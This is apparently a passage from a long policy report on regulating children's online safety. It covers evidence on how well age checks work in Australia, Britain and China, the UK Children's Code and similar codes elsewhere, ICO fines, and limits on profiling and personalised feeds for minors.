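So far, age checks have changed minors' behaviour much less than the checks' accuracy in tests would suggest. Three months after Australia set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, the share of 10- to 15-year-olds with an account had fallen from 52% to 42%, but the share using the restricted platforms had fallen only from 86% to 82%. Children who still had accounts most often said that the platform had not asked them to confirm their age. The evidence from Britain and China is harder to interpret because it mixes minors with adults.

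### Accuracy, detection and behaviour

People often treat a vendor's accuracy figure as if it showed how many minors a platform finds, or how much those minors' lives change. Each of these results needs different data:

| Measure | Data needed | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in a test | Faces, documents or accounts of people with confirmed ages | Minors who never face a check, and those who evade it |
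| Share of minors detected | An independent estimate of how many minors use the service, such as a survey | What those minors do next |
| Change in behaviour or wellbeing | Measurements before and after the rule, and a comparison group outside it | Which part of the rule caused the change |

Lueks and colleagues explain that the European Commission's guidelines for platforms separate an age check's accuracy from its reliability in real conditions and from its robustness, or resistance to circumvention. The guidelines treat a method that minors can easily bypass as ineffective.

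Suppose a face check stops 90% of 15-year-olds in a laboratory. If a platform asks only half of its 15-year-old users to take the check, and a fifth of those find a way around it, the check stops 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36% of them. The missed-minor rate is 64%, although the vendor can truthfully advertise 10%. Even perfect software would stop only 40%. A laboratory test doesn't measure how many users are asked to take the check or how many get around it, because every participant takes it and few try to cheat.

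No single organisation has all the numbers for this calculation. Ma and colleagues note that a document check is split between a user, a vendor and a platform, and that none of them controls the whole process. The vendor may know its error rate and the platform knows which users it asked for a check, but neither can count the minors who use someone else's account.

### Millions of removed accounts

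Australia's law requires platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from having accounts. eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, has focused on ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, YouTube and the game-streaming site Twitch. The platforms told eSafety that they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and more than 300,000 others by early March (eSafety, *Social Media Minimum Age*, 2026). The prime minister and the communications minister had already presented the 4.7 million figure as proof that the law "is working" (Albanese and Wells, *4.7 million accounts deactivated, removed or restricted*).

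eSafety warns against drawing conclusions about compliance from these counts. Some of the accounts were inactive, and many children had several. In the regulator's later survey, children with accounts had them on an average of 2.6 of the ten platforms before the law took effect. A child who loses an account and opens another can also add to the total twice. Above all, the counts don't show how many under-16s the platforms failed to find.

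The same problem affects companies' own figures. Meta (2026) reported removing more than 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts by 30 June 2026, over 500,000 of them before the law took effect. Its figure for the first year was 1.5 million teen accounts (iTnews, *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*). The increase could mean that Meta got better at finding minors, that more of them opened new accounts, or both.

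### What under-16s reported

For a better measure, eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 in November and December 2025, then again in March and April 2026:

| | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging platforms at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
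| Played online video games every day | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Said most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Had a parent who was unaware of their social media use (users only) | 23.3% | 33.3% |

About 13% of the children had an account before the law but not after it. Most of these children still used the platforms, either logged out or through someone else's account. Only 3% of all the children surveyed went from having an account to not using the platforms at all. Another 5% had an account at the second survey but not at the first.

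The survey has no comparison group, so it can't separate the law's effect from other changes. The children were about four months older the second time, and social media use normally rises with age. Some platforms had also started removing accounts before the law took effect, so the first survey may have missed a few early losses. Both problems would hide part of the law's effect. But some children may have been reluctant to admit to having an account they were no longer supposed to have, which would exaggerate the effect.

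Parents' answers suggest a larger effect. In an earlier eSafety survey of 898 parents of 8- to 15-year-olds, the share who said their child had an account fell from 49.7% before the law to 31.3% afterward. The two surveys covered different ages, and these parents gave the earlier figure from memory. Some parents also probably didn't know about accounts their children still had, especially since parents' awareness declined after the law took effect. Surveys of parents alone may therefore make age limits look more effective than they are.

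### Why so many accounts survived

Among the children who still had accounts, 50.2% said that a platform had not yet asked them to verify their age, 37.1% said that their account listed an age of 16 or over, and 18.2% said that an age check had got their age wrong. Children could give more than one reason. Deliberate evasion other than giving a false age was less common: 12.0% had used methods such as a disguised appearance or another person's ID, 10.9% had help from a parent, and 7.4% had used a VPN.

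A commercial survey by Pureprofile found a similar gap in coverage. Six months after the law took effect, only 31% of children had ever had a face scan, and close to half of those said they had passed as over 16, according to AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026). On those figures, face scans had correctly identified about one child in six as under 16.

eSafety suggests that children rarely used workarounds because they rarely needed them. If so, evasion would increase once platforms checked more users, and the low figures for VPNs say little about what would happen under stricter enforcement.

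Platforms have different responses to each kind of evasion:

- **False images.** Besides using liveness checks and certified camera input, platforms can limit the number of attempts, as Meta now has to do for some users.
- **False location.** A platform can compare a user's internet address with other evidence, such as the country of their app store account.
- **Borrowed or bought accounts.** The original age check may have been genuine, as with age-checked Roblox accounts that people resell. A platform can repeat the check when an account's behaviour changes, but this inconveniences legitimate users.
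- **Help from an adult.** A platform can limit how many accounts one identity document approves. It can do little about a parent who approves a single account for their own child.

Repeated checks don't always establish who is using an account. Fortune (2021) describes a Chinese online game in which someone played skillfully late one night on an account registered to a person in their sixties. The account had passed 17 face checks that year, but Tencent, which owns the game, couldn't determine whether the registered person had been playing.

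Some Australian platforms made evasion easy. eSafety found that some allowed ten or more attempts at the same age check, although good practice was no more than five. Some let users who had entered an under-16 birth date enter an older one a few hours later. Some required parents to prove parenthood, for example with a lawyer's letter, when they reported an underage child, but not when they vouched that a child was old enough. eSafety wants platforms to use a stronger method, such as a bank or ID check, when they have reason to doubt an earlier result.

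An age check probably made protection worse on at least one platform, which invited users who had already declared an age under 16 to take the check in case they had made a mistake. In the Australian trial of face estimation, 73% of 15-year-olds passed as 16. If 100 15-year-olds who had declared their real age took the check, and the software performed as it did in the trial, about 73 would keep their accounts. The platform could have removed all 100 by relying on their declared ages.

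### A comparison at the sixteenth birthday

Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) tried to supply the missing comparison group in an independent study, *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*. They surveyed 436 teenagers aged 12 to 16 before the law took effect and 408 of them about three months later. Their main analysis used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just below a threshold with people just above it. A teenager aged 15 years and 11 months should differ little from one aged 16 years and 1 month, except that the law covers only the younger one. If the law reduces social media use, use should rise sharply at 16.

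The researchers found no clear jump in daily use. They estimated a difference of 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −92 to +83 points, which is compatible with almost any effect. The estimate relied on only 87 teenagers whose ages were close enough to 16. The researchers had planned their sample to detect a difference of 45 points, so they would probably have missed a useful reduction of 10 or 15, and their result doesn't show that the law failed.

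Another problem is that the researchers classified teenagers by their age at the second survey. Anyone who had turned 16 since December therefore counted as outside the law, even though it had applied to them for part of the period. The analysis also gave these teenagers the most weight because they were closest to the threshold. If some of them had lost accounts and not returned, the jump at 16 would understate the law's effect. It would also understate the effect if 16-year-olds used a platform less because their younger friends had left.

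The simpler before-and-after figures may show an effect of the law. Daily social media use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over, an 18-point difference between the two changes. It barely changed among 12- and 13-year-olds. But the oldest group had only about 100 members, and many Australians start learning to drive or change schools around 16, so part of the difference may be unrelated to the law.

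The answers were mostly self-reported, but phone screenshots from some participants gave similar results for time spent. The sample was less representative than the regulator's, because two-thirds lived in New South Wales and the researchers recruited partly through social media adverts. The study's main finding still agreed with the regulator's. More than 86% of the under-16s surveyed had used a restricted platform in the past week, mostly through their own accounts.

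### Displacement and wellbeing

There is little sign so far that an age limit pushes minors towards services with fewer protections, including AI companions. eSafety found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots, assistants or companions. In the study by Barnes and colleagues, 23% to 40% of each age group thought they now spent less time with AI companions, and 8% to 12% thought they spent more. These figures are based on respondents' impressions rather than measured use, and the 16-year-olds, whom the law does not cover, answered the same questions.

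The evidence of a move towards messaging is better, as messaging increased in both studies. The regulator's survey also found small increases in the use of Pinterest, BeReal and Reddit, though Reddit is a restricted platform. Without a comparison group, these changes could be due to changing fashions or the children getting older.

Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing or offline activities, and 65.4% thought the law had not affected them. eSafety also saw no notable change in complaints about cyberbullying and image-based abuse in January and February 2026 compared with a year earlier. One would expect this when use has barely fallen. Even if the 13% of children who lost every account benefited greatly, the average benefit across the whole sample would be about an eighth of theirs, and a survey of 803 children could easily miss it.

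### Britain's VPN and traffic figures

In Britain, the Online Safety Act's duties to protect minors from pornography and other harmful content took effect in July 2025. Barnes and colleagues cite other sources reporting that access to pornographic websites fell by 30% to 50% and that VPN subscriptions surged, in some cases by more than 1,000%.

Neither figure measures minors' exposure. Most people who visit these sites or pay for a VPN are probably adults, many of whom object to showing an ID or their face. The traffic figure may also count people who switch to a VPN as lost visitors. If 40 of every 100 visits disappear from British traffic but 15 return with foreign addresses, the true fall is 25. Other visitors may move to sites that ignore the law. The VPN figure gives percentage growth, which can be large for a provider that started with few customers.

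To find out whether fewer minors see pornography, researchers would need to survey the same minors before and after July 2025, or record what their devices access, and compare the results with those from a similar country without the rule. The fall in traffic suggests that checking age before entry changes some people's behaviour. British rules don't let pornography sites rely on users declaring their own age, whereas many of the Australian children had never faced an age check. In a commentary on the Australian study, the researcher Amrit Kaur Purba wrote that passing a restriction into law is not the same as enforcing it (quoted in Psychiatric News).

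### China's playtime limits

China has tried a much stricter approach with games. From November 2019, companies had to register players under their real names and limit minors to 90 minutes of play on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays, according to *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*. In September 2021, the government cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., and only on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays.

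The largest evaluation, *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (2023), used records of more than 7 billion hours of play from over 2.4 billion player profiles. It compared the odds that a profile showed heavy play in a given week before and after the 2019 rule. The researchers, led by a team at the University of York, had decided in advance that only a twofold difference in the odds would matter in practice. The odds rose only slightly, to 1.14 times their earlier level. A further check on the 2021 limits did not change the conclusion.

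Play records avoid the misreporting that affects surveys, but this analysis covered Chinese profiles in general, not just those of minors. If minors made up a fifth of players and were as likely as adults to play heavily, the rule could have ended all their heavy play and lowered the overall rate by only a fifth, far less than the twofold change the researchers were looking for. A modest increase in heavy play among adults could have hidden even that drop.

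*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* also covers only one segment of the games industry, so minors could have played less in other segments or moved into this one from stricter ones. The study is good evidence that the rule did not greatly reduce heavy gaming among players as a whole, but it can't show what happened among minors.

### The case for delay and friction

Supporters of age limits argue that a rule can help without full compliance. When the Australian law took effect, the eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said it would "create normative change" and give young people a reprieve from persuasive design, but acknowledged that no single measure was a "silver bullet" (eSafety's *Australia makes history with the social media minimum age*). After the three-month results, the government compared the law to a minimum drinking age (iTnews' *Gov defends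 social media ban after study shows most teens still online*). Few people would abolish a drinking age because some 17-year-olds drink, but they would still expect it to reduce drinking.

There is some support for the argument about norms, which is that a parent can refuse more easily when fewer of the child's friends have accounts. In the eSafety survey, the share of parents who felt pressure to conform to what other parents allowed fell from 22.6% to 17.3%, and the share of children who thought that those without social media were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. But the share of children who believed that most of their peers use social media fell by 11 points, while actual use of the restricted platforms fell by only about 4. Publicity about the law may have caused some of the drop in that belief, and the belief could recover as children notice that their friends still use the platforms.

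Friction may also reduce harm even when a child keeps using a platform. One child told eSafety that viewing as a guest was "limited", and someone without an account is harder for strangers to contact. But a 14-year-old who keeps an account by claiming to be an adult may lose the safer defaults the platform gives teens.

The strongest argument for delay concerns children who haven't started using social media. Barnes and colleagues suggest that the law may help children under 8 most, and that its full effects may take a decade to appear. *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) reports research that links the age of first use to adolescents' mental health. Families that delay social media may also differ from others in other ways, so such a link wouldn't prove that a legal delay has the same benefit. The regulator's two-year evaluation can't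 show whether it does, because the youngest children it recruited were already 10.

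## What do age-appropriate design codes require?

Age-appropriate design codes require companies to assess how a service could harm minors before launching it, and to give minors default settings that reveal little about them. The UK's Children's Code came first, and most later codes borrow from it. Under several of them, a company can skip age checks if it gives every user the minors' protections. The UK regulator has persuaded a number of platforms to change their defaults but has issued few fines, and those mainly concerned children under 13 whom the platforms had failed to keep out.

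### Who has to follow the UK code

*Age appropriate design*, the code that the Data Protection Act 2018 required the ICO to write, covers online services that use personal data and are "likely to be accessed by children" in the UK. A child is anyone under 18. Companies had until 2 September 2021 to conform. The code applies to games, social platforms, search engines, streaming services and connected toys, including free ones funded by advertising. It applies regardless of the technology used, so it can also cover a chatbot or an AI game character. Online counselling services are exempt.

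"Likely" means more probable than not. A company has to consider how much its service appeals to minors and what it does to keep them out. If it decides that minors are unlikely to use the service, it should record its reasons, and reconsider if a significant number use it anyway. Parliament chose this wording because laws that cover only services designed for children had missed many of the services children use. COPPA covers general-audience services much more narrowly because of its "actual knowledge" test.

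The code doesn't apply to an adults-only service that keeps minors out, so a company that runs one should focus on doing that. This means gambling sites don't have to be made suitable for children, but it also gives companies a way to avoid the code by raising their minimum age to 18.

The code sets out how the ICO interprets data protection law for services that minors use. It is not a separate law, but the ICO must take it into account when judging whether a company has complied with data protection law, and so must the courts where it is relevant. A company that ignores the code will find it harder to show that it used minors' data fairly. Serious breaches of the underlying law can bring a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

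### The fifteen standards

A company must meet every standard that is relevant to its service. Grouped by what they change, they are:

| What changes | Standards | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| How the company makes decisions | 1 Best interests; 2 Impact assessments; 3 Age-appropriate application | Put minors' interests first, write down the risks, and decide who gets the protections |
| What it does with data | 5 Detrimental use; 8 Data minimisation; 9 Data sharing | Collect little, share it only for a compelling reason, and don't use it in ways known to harm minors |
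| Starting settings | 7 Default settings; 10 Geolocation; 12 Profiling | High privacy, with location and profiling off unless there is a compelling reason |
| How it explains and presents choices | 4 Transparency; 11 Parental controls; 13 Nudge techniques | Use language a minor understands, show when a parent is monitoring, and don't steer minors towards less privacy |
| Whether it keeps its promises | 6 Policies and community standards; 15 Online tools | Enforce its own rules, and make it easy to complain or delete data |
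| Physical products | 14 Connected toys and devices | Build in the tools needed to meet the other standards |

Standard 6 requires a company whose terms bar children under 13 to enforce that limit, so a chatbot that keeps talking after a user types "i am 9 years old" could be a problem under the code even if nothing in the chat is harmful.

### Best interests of the child

The first standard, which comes from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, says that the best interests of the child must be "a primary consideration" in the design of a service. A company may still pursue a profit, but the ICO thinks it unlikely that commercial interests will outweigh a child's right to privacy.

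Children's interests include protection from exploitation, but also play, friendship, access to information and the chance to form their own views. A company therefore can't assume that removing a feature is always the safe choice. A 16-year-old who asks a chatbot about contraception has an interest in getting an answer and in keeping the question from her parents.

This breadth is also the standard's weakness. A chatbot's memory may comfort a lonely teenager and also keep him up until 2 a.m., and the code doesn't explain how to weigh these effects, so two honest companies could reach opposite conclusions. The standard's practical effect comes mostly from the impact assessment, where a company has to write down its reasoning and the ICO can later read it.

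### Establish age, or protect everyone

Standard 3 lets a company choose how to apply the other standards. It first considers the risks that its use of data creates for minors, then how sure it is of its users' ages. If it is sure enough for that level of risk, it can apply the protections to minors alone. Otherwise, it has three options:

- make the service less risky, for example by collecting less data;
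- improve its knowledge of users' ages;
- apply the standards to everyone, whatever age they have declared.

The code doesn't specify an acceptable error rate. It accepts age declaration for low-risk uses of data or in combination with other methods, and advises against making identity documents the only option unless the risks warrant it. A company that collects data to establish age can't use it for anything else, such as advertising or birthday offers.

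In the earlier example of 10,000 chatbot users, the age check left 100 minors on adult settings. If the company instead protects everyone by default, no minor starts on adult settings, but all 9,000 adults start on protective ones. Most adults lose little, because they can change the settings in a few taps. Minors who claimed to be adults can do the same, so this option works best for settings that people rarely bother to change.

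A company can protect everyone without treating adults as children. It should still use what it knows about users' ages, for instance by showing a user who says they are 12 a privacy notice written for that age.

Platforms with a minimum age have less choice about whether to check ages. The ICO says in *Reddit issued with £14.47m fine for children’s privacy failures* (2026) that they must enforce the minimum with robust age checks. Most large social platforms bar children under 13, so they must identify those children even if they avoid distinguishing 15-year-olds from 25-year-olds.

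### Defaults, data and nudges

Many minors never change their settings, so the code emphasises the defaults. Under high privacy settings, other users can't see a minor's data unless the minor allows it, and the company can use the data only as needed to run the service. Any other use, including personalisation, stays off until the minor turns it on. Settings for features added in software updates must also start at high privacy.

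A company doesn't have to offer a privacy setting for data that its "core service" needs. A map app, for example, can't give directions without the user's location. This exemption is the most obvious loophole in the standard, because a company can describe almost any feature as core. A social platform might argue that its personalised feed is the whole product. The ICO warns that it will look very carefully at such claims.

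The code applies data minimisation to each feature separately. It gives the example of a music service that lets users search for tracks, recommends new ones, and shows friends what a user is listening to. A minor who only wants to search shouldn't have to provide a listening history, and the company must ask about recommendations and sharing separately. The company may also collect data only while the minor is knowingly using the feature it relates to, so a map app must stop tracking a minor's location once they reach their destination.

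A nudge is a design feature that steers a user towards the option the designer prefers. The code's examples include a large green "yes" beside a "no" in small print, and a low-privacy option that takes one click when the high-privacy one takes six. Companies may not nudge minors into giving unnecessary data or weakening their privacy settings. Nor may they nudge minors to lie about their age, for instance by preselecting an older age range.

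Nudges in the other direction are welcome. A game can suggest a break or steer a seven-year-old towards asking a parent. For teenagers, the ICO prefers neutral explanations that make them think about the choice.

The nudging standard is mainly about privacy, so it doesn't directly cover designs that keep minors playing, but other parts of the code do. For example, the standard on detrimental use of data calls for pause buttons that let children stop without losing their progress, and the profiling standard lists notifications timed to a user's inactivity among the things that may harm minors.

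### Worked example: a game character with a memory

A hypothetical studio runs a social game popular with 10- to 16-year-olds. Players enter a birth date that nobody checks. The studio wants to add a talking fox, powered by a language model, that remembers what each player has told it. Under the code, the studio must complete a seven-step impact assessment before it launches the fox.

The first step is to identify whether an assessment is needed. An online service that minors are likely to use needs one, and it needs a new one if it significantly changes how it uses data.

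**2. Describe the processing.** The studio lists the messages the fox collects, the facts it stores, and anything it infers, such as a player's mood. The studio must also state its commercial interests. Players who feel that the fox knows them may play longer and spend more. If an outside company supplies the language model, the studio needs to record what that company receives.

**3. Consult.** The ICO expects larger companies to consult minors and parents in most cases. The studio could test whether 11-year-olds understand that if they tell the fox a secret, it will still remember it next month. The studio should also consider consulting an expert in child development, since this is a novel use of data.

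**4. Assess necessity.** The fox needs the last few messages to hold a conversation, and game records that the studio already has to congratulate a player on finishing a quest. It doesn't need to remember that the player's parents are separating. The studio should therefore treat memory of personal conversations as an extra feature.

**5. Identify the risks.** The code lists about a dozen kinds of harm to consider. A small chance of serious harm can count as high risk. Several of them apply to the fox:

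| Risk | How the memory could contribute | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive use and lost sleep | The fox mentions a player's worries to draw them back | It never sends messages to players who are away |
| Exploitation by other people | Someone who gets into the account asks the fox for secrets | It stores no addresses, schools or intimate details |
| Harmful content | A remark about dieting shapes months of replies | It stores nothing about health, and the studio tests replies over long conversations |
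| Commercial pressure | The fox knows what a player wants and suggests buying it | The shop and advertisers can't use the conversations |
| Loss of control over data | A player forgets what they said | A page lists every stored memory, with a delete button |

**6. Reduce them.** The studio also has to decide whom the protections cover. It has only unchecked birth dates, which are weak evidence for a feature this personal. The simplest answer is to give everyone the same defaults:

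- Memory between sessions is off, and the fox starts each session knowing only the player's progress in the game.
- The studio deletes conversations when the session ends, unless it needs one to handle a safety report.
- It doesn't use them for adverts, shop offers or training models.
- Other players can't see them.
- Location is off.
- The fox sends no notifications.

A player who tries to turn the memory on sees a short explanation and two equally prominent buttons. The player can allow it permanently or only for that session, and switching it off is just as easy. The screen suggests that younger players ask an adult. If the studio relies on consent as its legal basis, children under 13 need a parent's permission. The code also mentions further age checks when someone changes a risky setting, so the studio could ask for better evidence of age only when a player tries to turn the memory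 on.

**7. The studio records its conclusions**, along with the advice of its data protection officer if it has one. If a high risk remains, it must consult the ICO before launch. Publishing the assessment is good practice but optional.

Another studio could choose different defaults. If its whole game were about befriending the fox, it might argue that memory is the core service and needs no switch. It would have a better case than a studio that added the fox to a racing game, but it would still have to limit what the game stores and show that the design takes account of minors' best interests.

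### A new duty in the law itself

Part of this reasoning has been in UK legislation since February 2026. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 requires companies to take account of "children's higher protection matters" when they design data handling for services that minors are likely to use. They must consider how best to protect and support these children. They must also consider that children may be less aware of the risks and of their rights, and that their needs vary with age and stage of development.

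This duty binds companies directly, but it is quite vague, because a company can take something into account and then decide against it. The law doesn't mention private accounts or any other setting, so the details still come from the code. In its *Children's Code Strategy progress update* (2025), the ICO planned to start updating its guidance in 2026 and to consider what the Act means for the code.

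### Codes in other places

The later codes keep most of the UK's ideas but differ in what they require and how binding they are. All the codes below define minors as people under 18.

| Code | Services covered | Main duties | Age checks | Enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act | Larger businesses' services that minors are likely to use | Impact assessments, high-privacy defaults, limits on data use | Estimate age to suit the risk, or protect everyone | Attorney general; up to $7,500 per affected child | Passed in 2022; courts have blocked all or part of it since 2023 |
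| Maryland Kids Code | Larger businesses' services that minors are reasonably likely to use | Best interests, impact assessments, high-privacy defaults | Not required | Attorney general; up to $7,500 per affected child | Took effect in October 2024 |
| Vermont Age-Appropriate Design Code Act | Online businesses' services that minors are reasonably likely to use | Avoid foreseeable compulsive use, emotional distress and discrimination; high-privacy defaults | Attorney general sets rules on methods | Attorney general, under consumer protection law | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
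| Nebraska Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act | Larger online services, for users known to be minors | Protective defaults, tools to limit contact and time, parental tools | Not required | Attorney general; up to $50,000 per violation | Took effect on 1 January 2026 |
| EU guidelines under Article 28 of the Digital Services Act | Online platforms open to minors, except small companies | Private accounts, safer recommendations, features that encourage excessive use off by default | Method must suit the risk and meet five criteria | European Commission and national regulators; up to 6% of turnover under the Act | Published in July 2025; not binding |
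| Australian Children's Online Privacy Code (draft) | Social media, messaging, games with chat and many websites that minors are likely to use | Only strictly necessary data by default, and only in line with best interests | Take reasonable steps to establish age, or apply the code to everyone | Privacy regulator; civil penalties | Due for registration by 10 December 2026 |

California and Maryland copied the UK's requirement for impact assessments. Vermont and Nebraska left it out and regulate product design more directly, after a federal appeals court found California's version probably unconstitutional. Nebraska's law is the easiest to comply with for a company that doesn't know its users' ages, because the duties depend on the company knowing that a user is a minor. As with COPPA, this gives companies a reason to avoid learning users' ages.

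#### The European guidelines

Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security. The European Commission will use its guidelines to judge whether they do. A platform can use measures other than those in the guidelines, but it will have to show that they work.

A platform should first consider whether it needs an age check. The five criteria for a check are the accuracy, reliability and robustness described earlier, plus non-intrusiveness (collecting no more data than the purpose needs) and non-discrimination.

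The guidelines recommend age verification for pornography, gambling and other services restricted to adults, and where a law sets a minimum age. Age estimation can be enough for medium risks. They reject age declaration because it is neither reliable nor robust. The face checks in the Australian trial would have trouble meeting these criteria at a threshold of 16, where they passed most 15-year-olds.

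The European guidelines also cover AI features. A platform shouldn't turn on a chatbot automatically for minors or entice them to use it. The guidelines apply only to online platforms, which make users' content available to the public. A social game where players publish their own creations may count, but a single-player game with the same chatbot would not.

The guidelines could soon matter less. LaCasse reports in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* that the proposed Kids Act would make safety by design mandatory for platforms.

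#### Australia's stricter draft

Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), published its draft *Privacy (Children's Online Privacy) Code 2026* on 31 March 2026. Several of its rules are firmer than the UK's. Under the draft, companies must generally collect a child's data only in ways consistent with the child's best interests, whereas in the UK those interests are one primary consideration among others.

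Companies must also take reasonable steps to establish a user's age before they collect any other personal information. They may collect the information needed for the age check, but must usually destroy any sensitive information from it as soon as practicable. A company that applies the rest of the code to all its users does not have to establish their ages.

Consent also works differently, as a child can consent alone only from 15, compared with 13 in the UK. Below that age, a parent must normally consent, and the company must take reasonable steps to confirm that the adult is responsible for the child. For some uses, the child must agree as well. Consent lasts at most 12 months. A 14-year-old who wanted the fox to remember her would probably need a parent's permission every year, because her conversations with it are likely to include health or other sensitive information.

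Minors could also require a company to destroy data about them, with some exceptions, and the company would normally have 30 days to respond. Companies would have to publish a register of their impact assessments (The Lawyer Mag, *OAIC publishes Children’s Online Privacy Code draft*), so outsiders could at least see which assessments exist, which the UK code does not guarantee. Penalties would reach A$3.3 million, and more for serious interference with privacy (Read, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *OAIC's Children's Online Privacy Code*).

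The final version may differ from the draft. The OAIC received 135 written submissions on the draft, as well as several hundred responses from children and parents. At the start of December, the regulator's project page, *Children's Online Privacy Code*, still listed registration as due by 10 December.

Canada has taken a softer approach by issuing guidance. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Children’s privacy code* (2026), published in October, sets out how organisations should handle children's data and covers many of the same topics as the UK code, including impact assessments, high-privacy defaults and deceptive design.

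### What the UK code has changed

The best official record is the ICO's review of 32 social media and video platforms, which began in April 2024. By December 2025, the ICO counted 11 platforms that had made improvements. It had questions about the default privacy settings of 12 of the 32:

| Outcome | Platforms |
|---|---|
| Already had good practice | Soda, Vimeo, Wizz |
| Made the changes the ICO wanted | Dailymotion, Hoop, Twitch, Viber |
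| Made some of them | Vero, WeAre8 |
| Restricted the service to adults | BeFriend, Flickr |
| Unavailable in the UK | Triller |

The changes included private profiles by default and limits on who can see a minor's account. X stopped showing adverts to minors, and platforms including BeReal changed how they share locations. BeFriend and Flickr left the code's scope by changing their terms. Changing the terms protects minors only if the platforms keep them out, and it takes the service away from teenagers who were using it without trouble.

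The ICO's update gives two figures for the number of children affected: "over three million child users across several platforms" and at least one million UK children who benefited from its interventions. The larger figure may count a child once for each platform, or include improvements that companies made without pressure from the ICO. Both figures count children whose platforms changed, so they don't show how many children kept the new settings or whether fewer strangers contacted them.

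*Five years of the Children's Code*, by the 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights charity that campaigned for the code, credits it with a wider shift in how companies protect children. Private accounts, muted notifications at night and less profiling were far from standard five years ago, and large companies have since announced similar protections in the United States. This is plausible, though other laws, lawsuits and bad publicity were pushing companies in the same direction.

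#### Three fines

The largest recent fine was £14.47 million, which the ICO imposed on Reddit in February 2026. Reddit's terms barred children under 13, but it had no measures to check users' ages until July 2025, so it had no lawful basis for using the data of the many under-13s on the site. It also had not assessed the risks to minors before January 2025, even though it allowed users aged 13 and over. Reddit appealed in April but withdrew the appeal in December, which made the fine final (Wraight, 2026, *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn*). The company still disagrees with the decision (Smalley, 2026, *Reddit agrees to nearly $19 million fine*).

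The fine equals only about five days of Reddit's advertising revenue, which PPC Land's *Reddit fined £14.47m by UK regulator over children's data failures* puts at $358.6 million for the first quarter of 2025. The ICO fined MediaLab, the owner of the image-sharing site Imgur, £247,590 for similar failings earlier in the same month as Reddit, according to the same article.

TikTok agreed in September 2026 to pay a £12.7 million fine from 2023, according to The News International's *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (2026). That case also concerned children under 13, and the failings occurred before companies had to conform to the code.

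The ICO has used its strongest powers on age limits. It has relied on persuasion for the code's rules on default settings and manipulative buttons, and none of these fines was for breaking them. Reddit now verifies age for mature content, but even after the ICO's case it still relies on users declaring their age when they open an account. The ICO considers this easy to bypass and is keeping it under review.

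#### Is enforcement too weak?

The 5Rights Foundation wants the ICO to explain what it finds, what it has asked companies to change, and whether they have done it. The foundation also cites research by Steve Wood for a centre at the London School of Economics, which found that regulation affects how platforms protect children. But the research also found that some companies are moving from built-in protections to tools that minors or parents have to switch on. If that continues, it will undo the most useful part of the code, since many minors never change their settings.

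The criticism is only partly fair on openness. The ICO named the platforms in its review and described many of the changes. But it did not launch the strategy behind that review until 2024, about two and a half years after the deadline for companies to conform. In December 2025 it was still examining the maps on Snapchat and Instagram, which are far more popular with British teenagers than most of the platforms it had dealt with.

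The charity's main proposal is to put the code into primary legislation. This would let the ICO act on a breach of a standard without first showing a breach of general data protection law. It would do less to speed up enforcement, because the ICO can already fine a company 4% of its turnover but rarely fines anyone over the code.

The ICO next planned to monitor ten popular mobile games, starting with privacy settings, location and targeted advertising. AI characters were not among these initial priorities, so the regulator might not notice for some time if a studio launched the fox character without a proper assessment.

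## How are profiling and personalised feeds limited for minors?

Rules for minors restrict targeted advertising most strictly, personalised feeds less strictly, and an AI system's memory of past conversations hardly at all. The EU bans adverts based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor, while New York and California allow personalised feeds if a parent consents. An audit of TikTok in Germany suggests that the EU ban works for the adverts it covers, but most of the promotional videos that minors' accounts received fell outside it. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether turning off personalisation reduces the amount of harmful material minors see.

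### Four uses of the same data

Suppose the hypothetical 15-year-old watches makeup videos to the end and skips most others. The platform can show her makeup adverts, or put more makeup videos in her feed. It can work out when she usually opens the app and send a notification just then. If she also talks to the platform's chatbot, the company can store what she says about her skin and use it in a conversation next week. Lawmakers treat these four uses differently:

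| Rule | Adverts | Feed ranking | Notifications | AI memory | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Children's Code | Profiling off by default | Profiling off by default, with exceptions | Prompts timed to inactivity count as potentially harmful | Off by default if it involves profiling | Companies had to conform by September 2021 |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 28(2) | No adverts based on profiling | Outside the ban | Outside the ban | Outside the ban | Applies since 2024 |
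| New York SAFE for Kids Act | Not covered | Needs a parent's consent | Need a parent's consent at night | Not covered | Takes effect on 25 January 2027 |
| California SB 976 | Not covered | Needs a parent's consent | Court blocked the limits in 2024 | Not covered | Appeal court let most of it take effect in September 2025 |
| Amended COPPA rule (under 13 only) | Separate parental consent for sharing data with advertisers | Mostly allowed | Not restricted | Parental consent, and no indefinite storage | Compliance deadline was 22 April 2026 |

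### How a recommender ranks a feed

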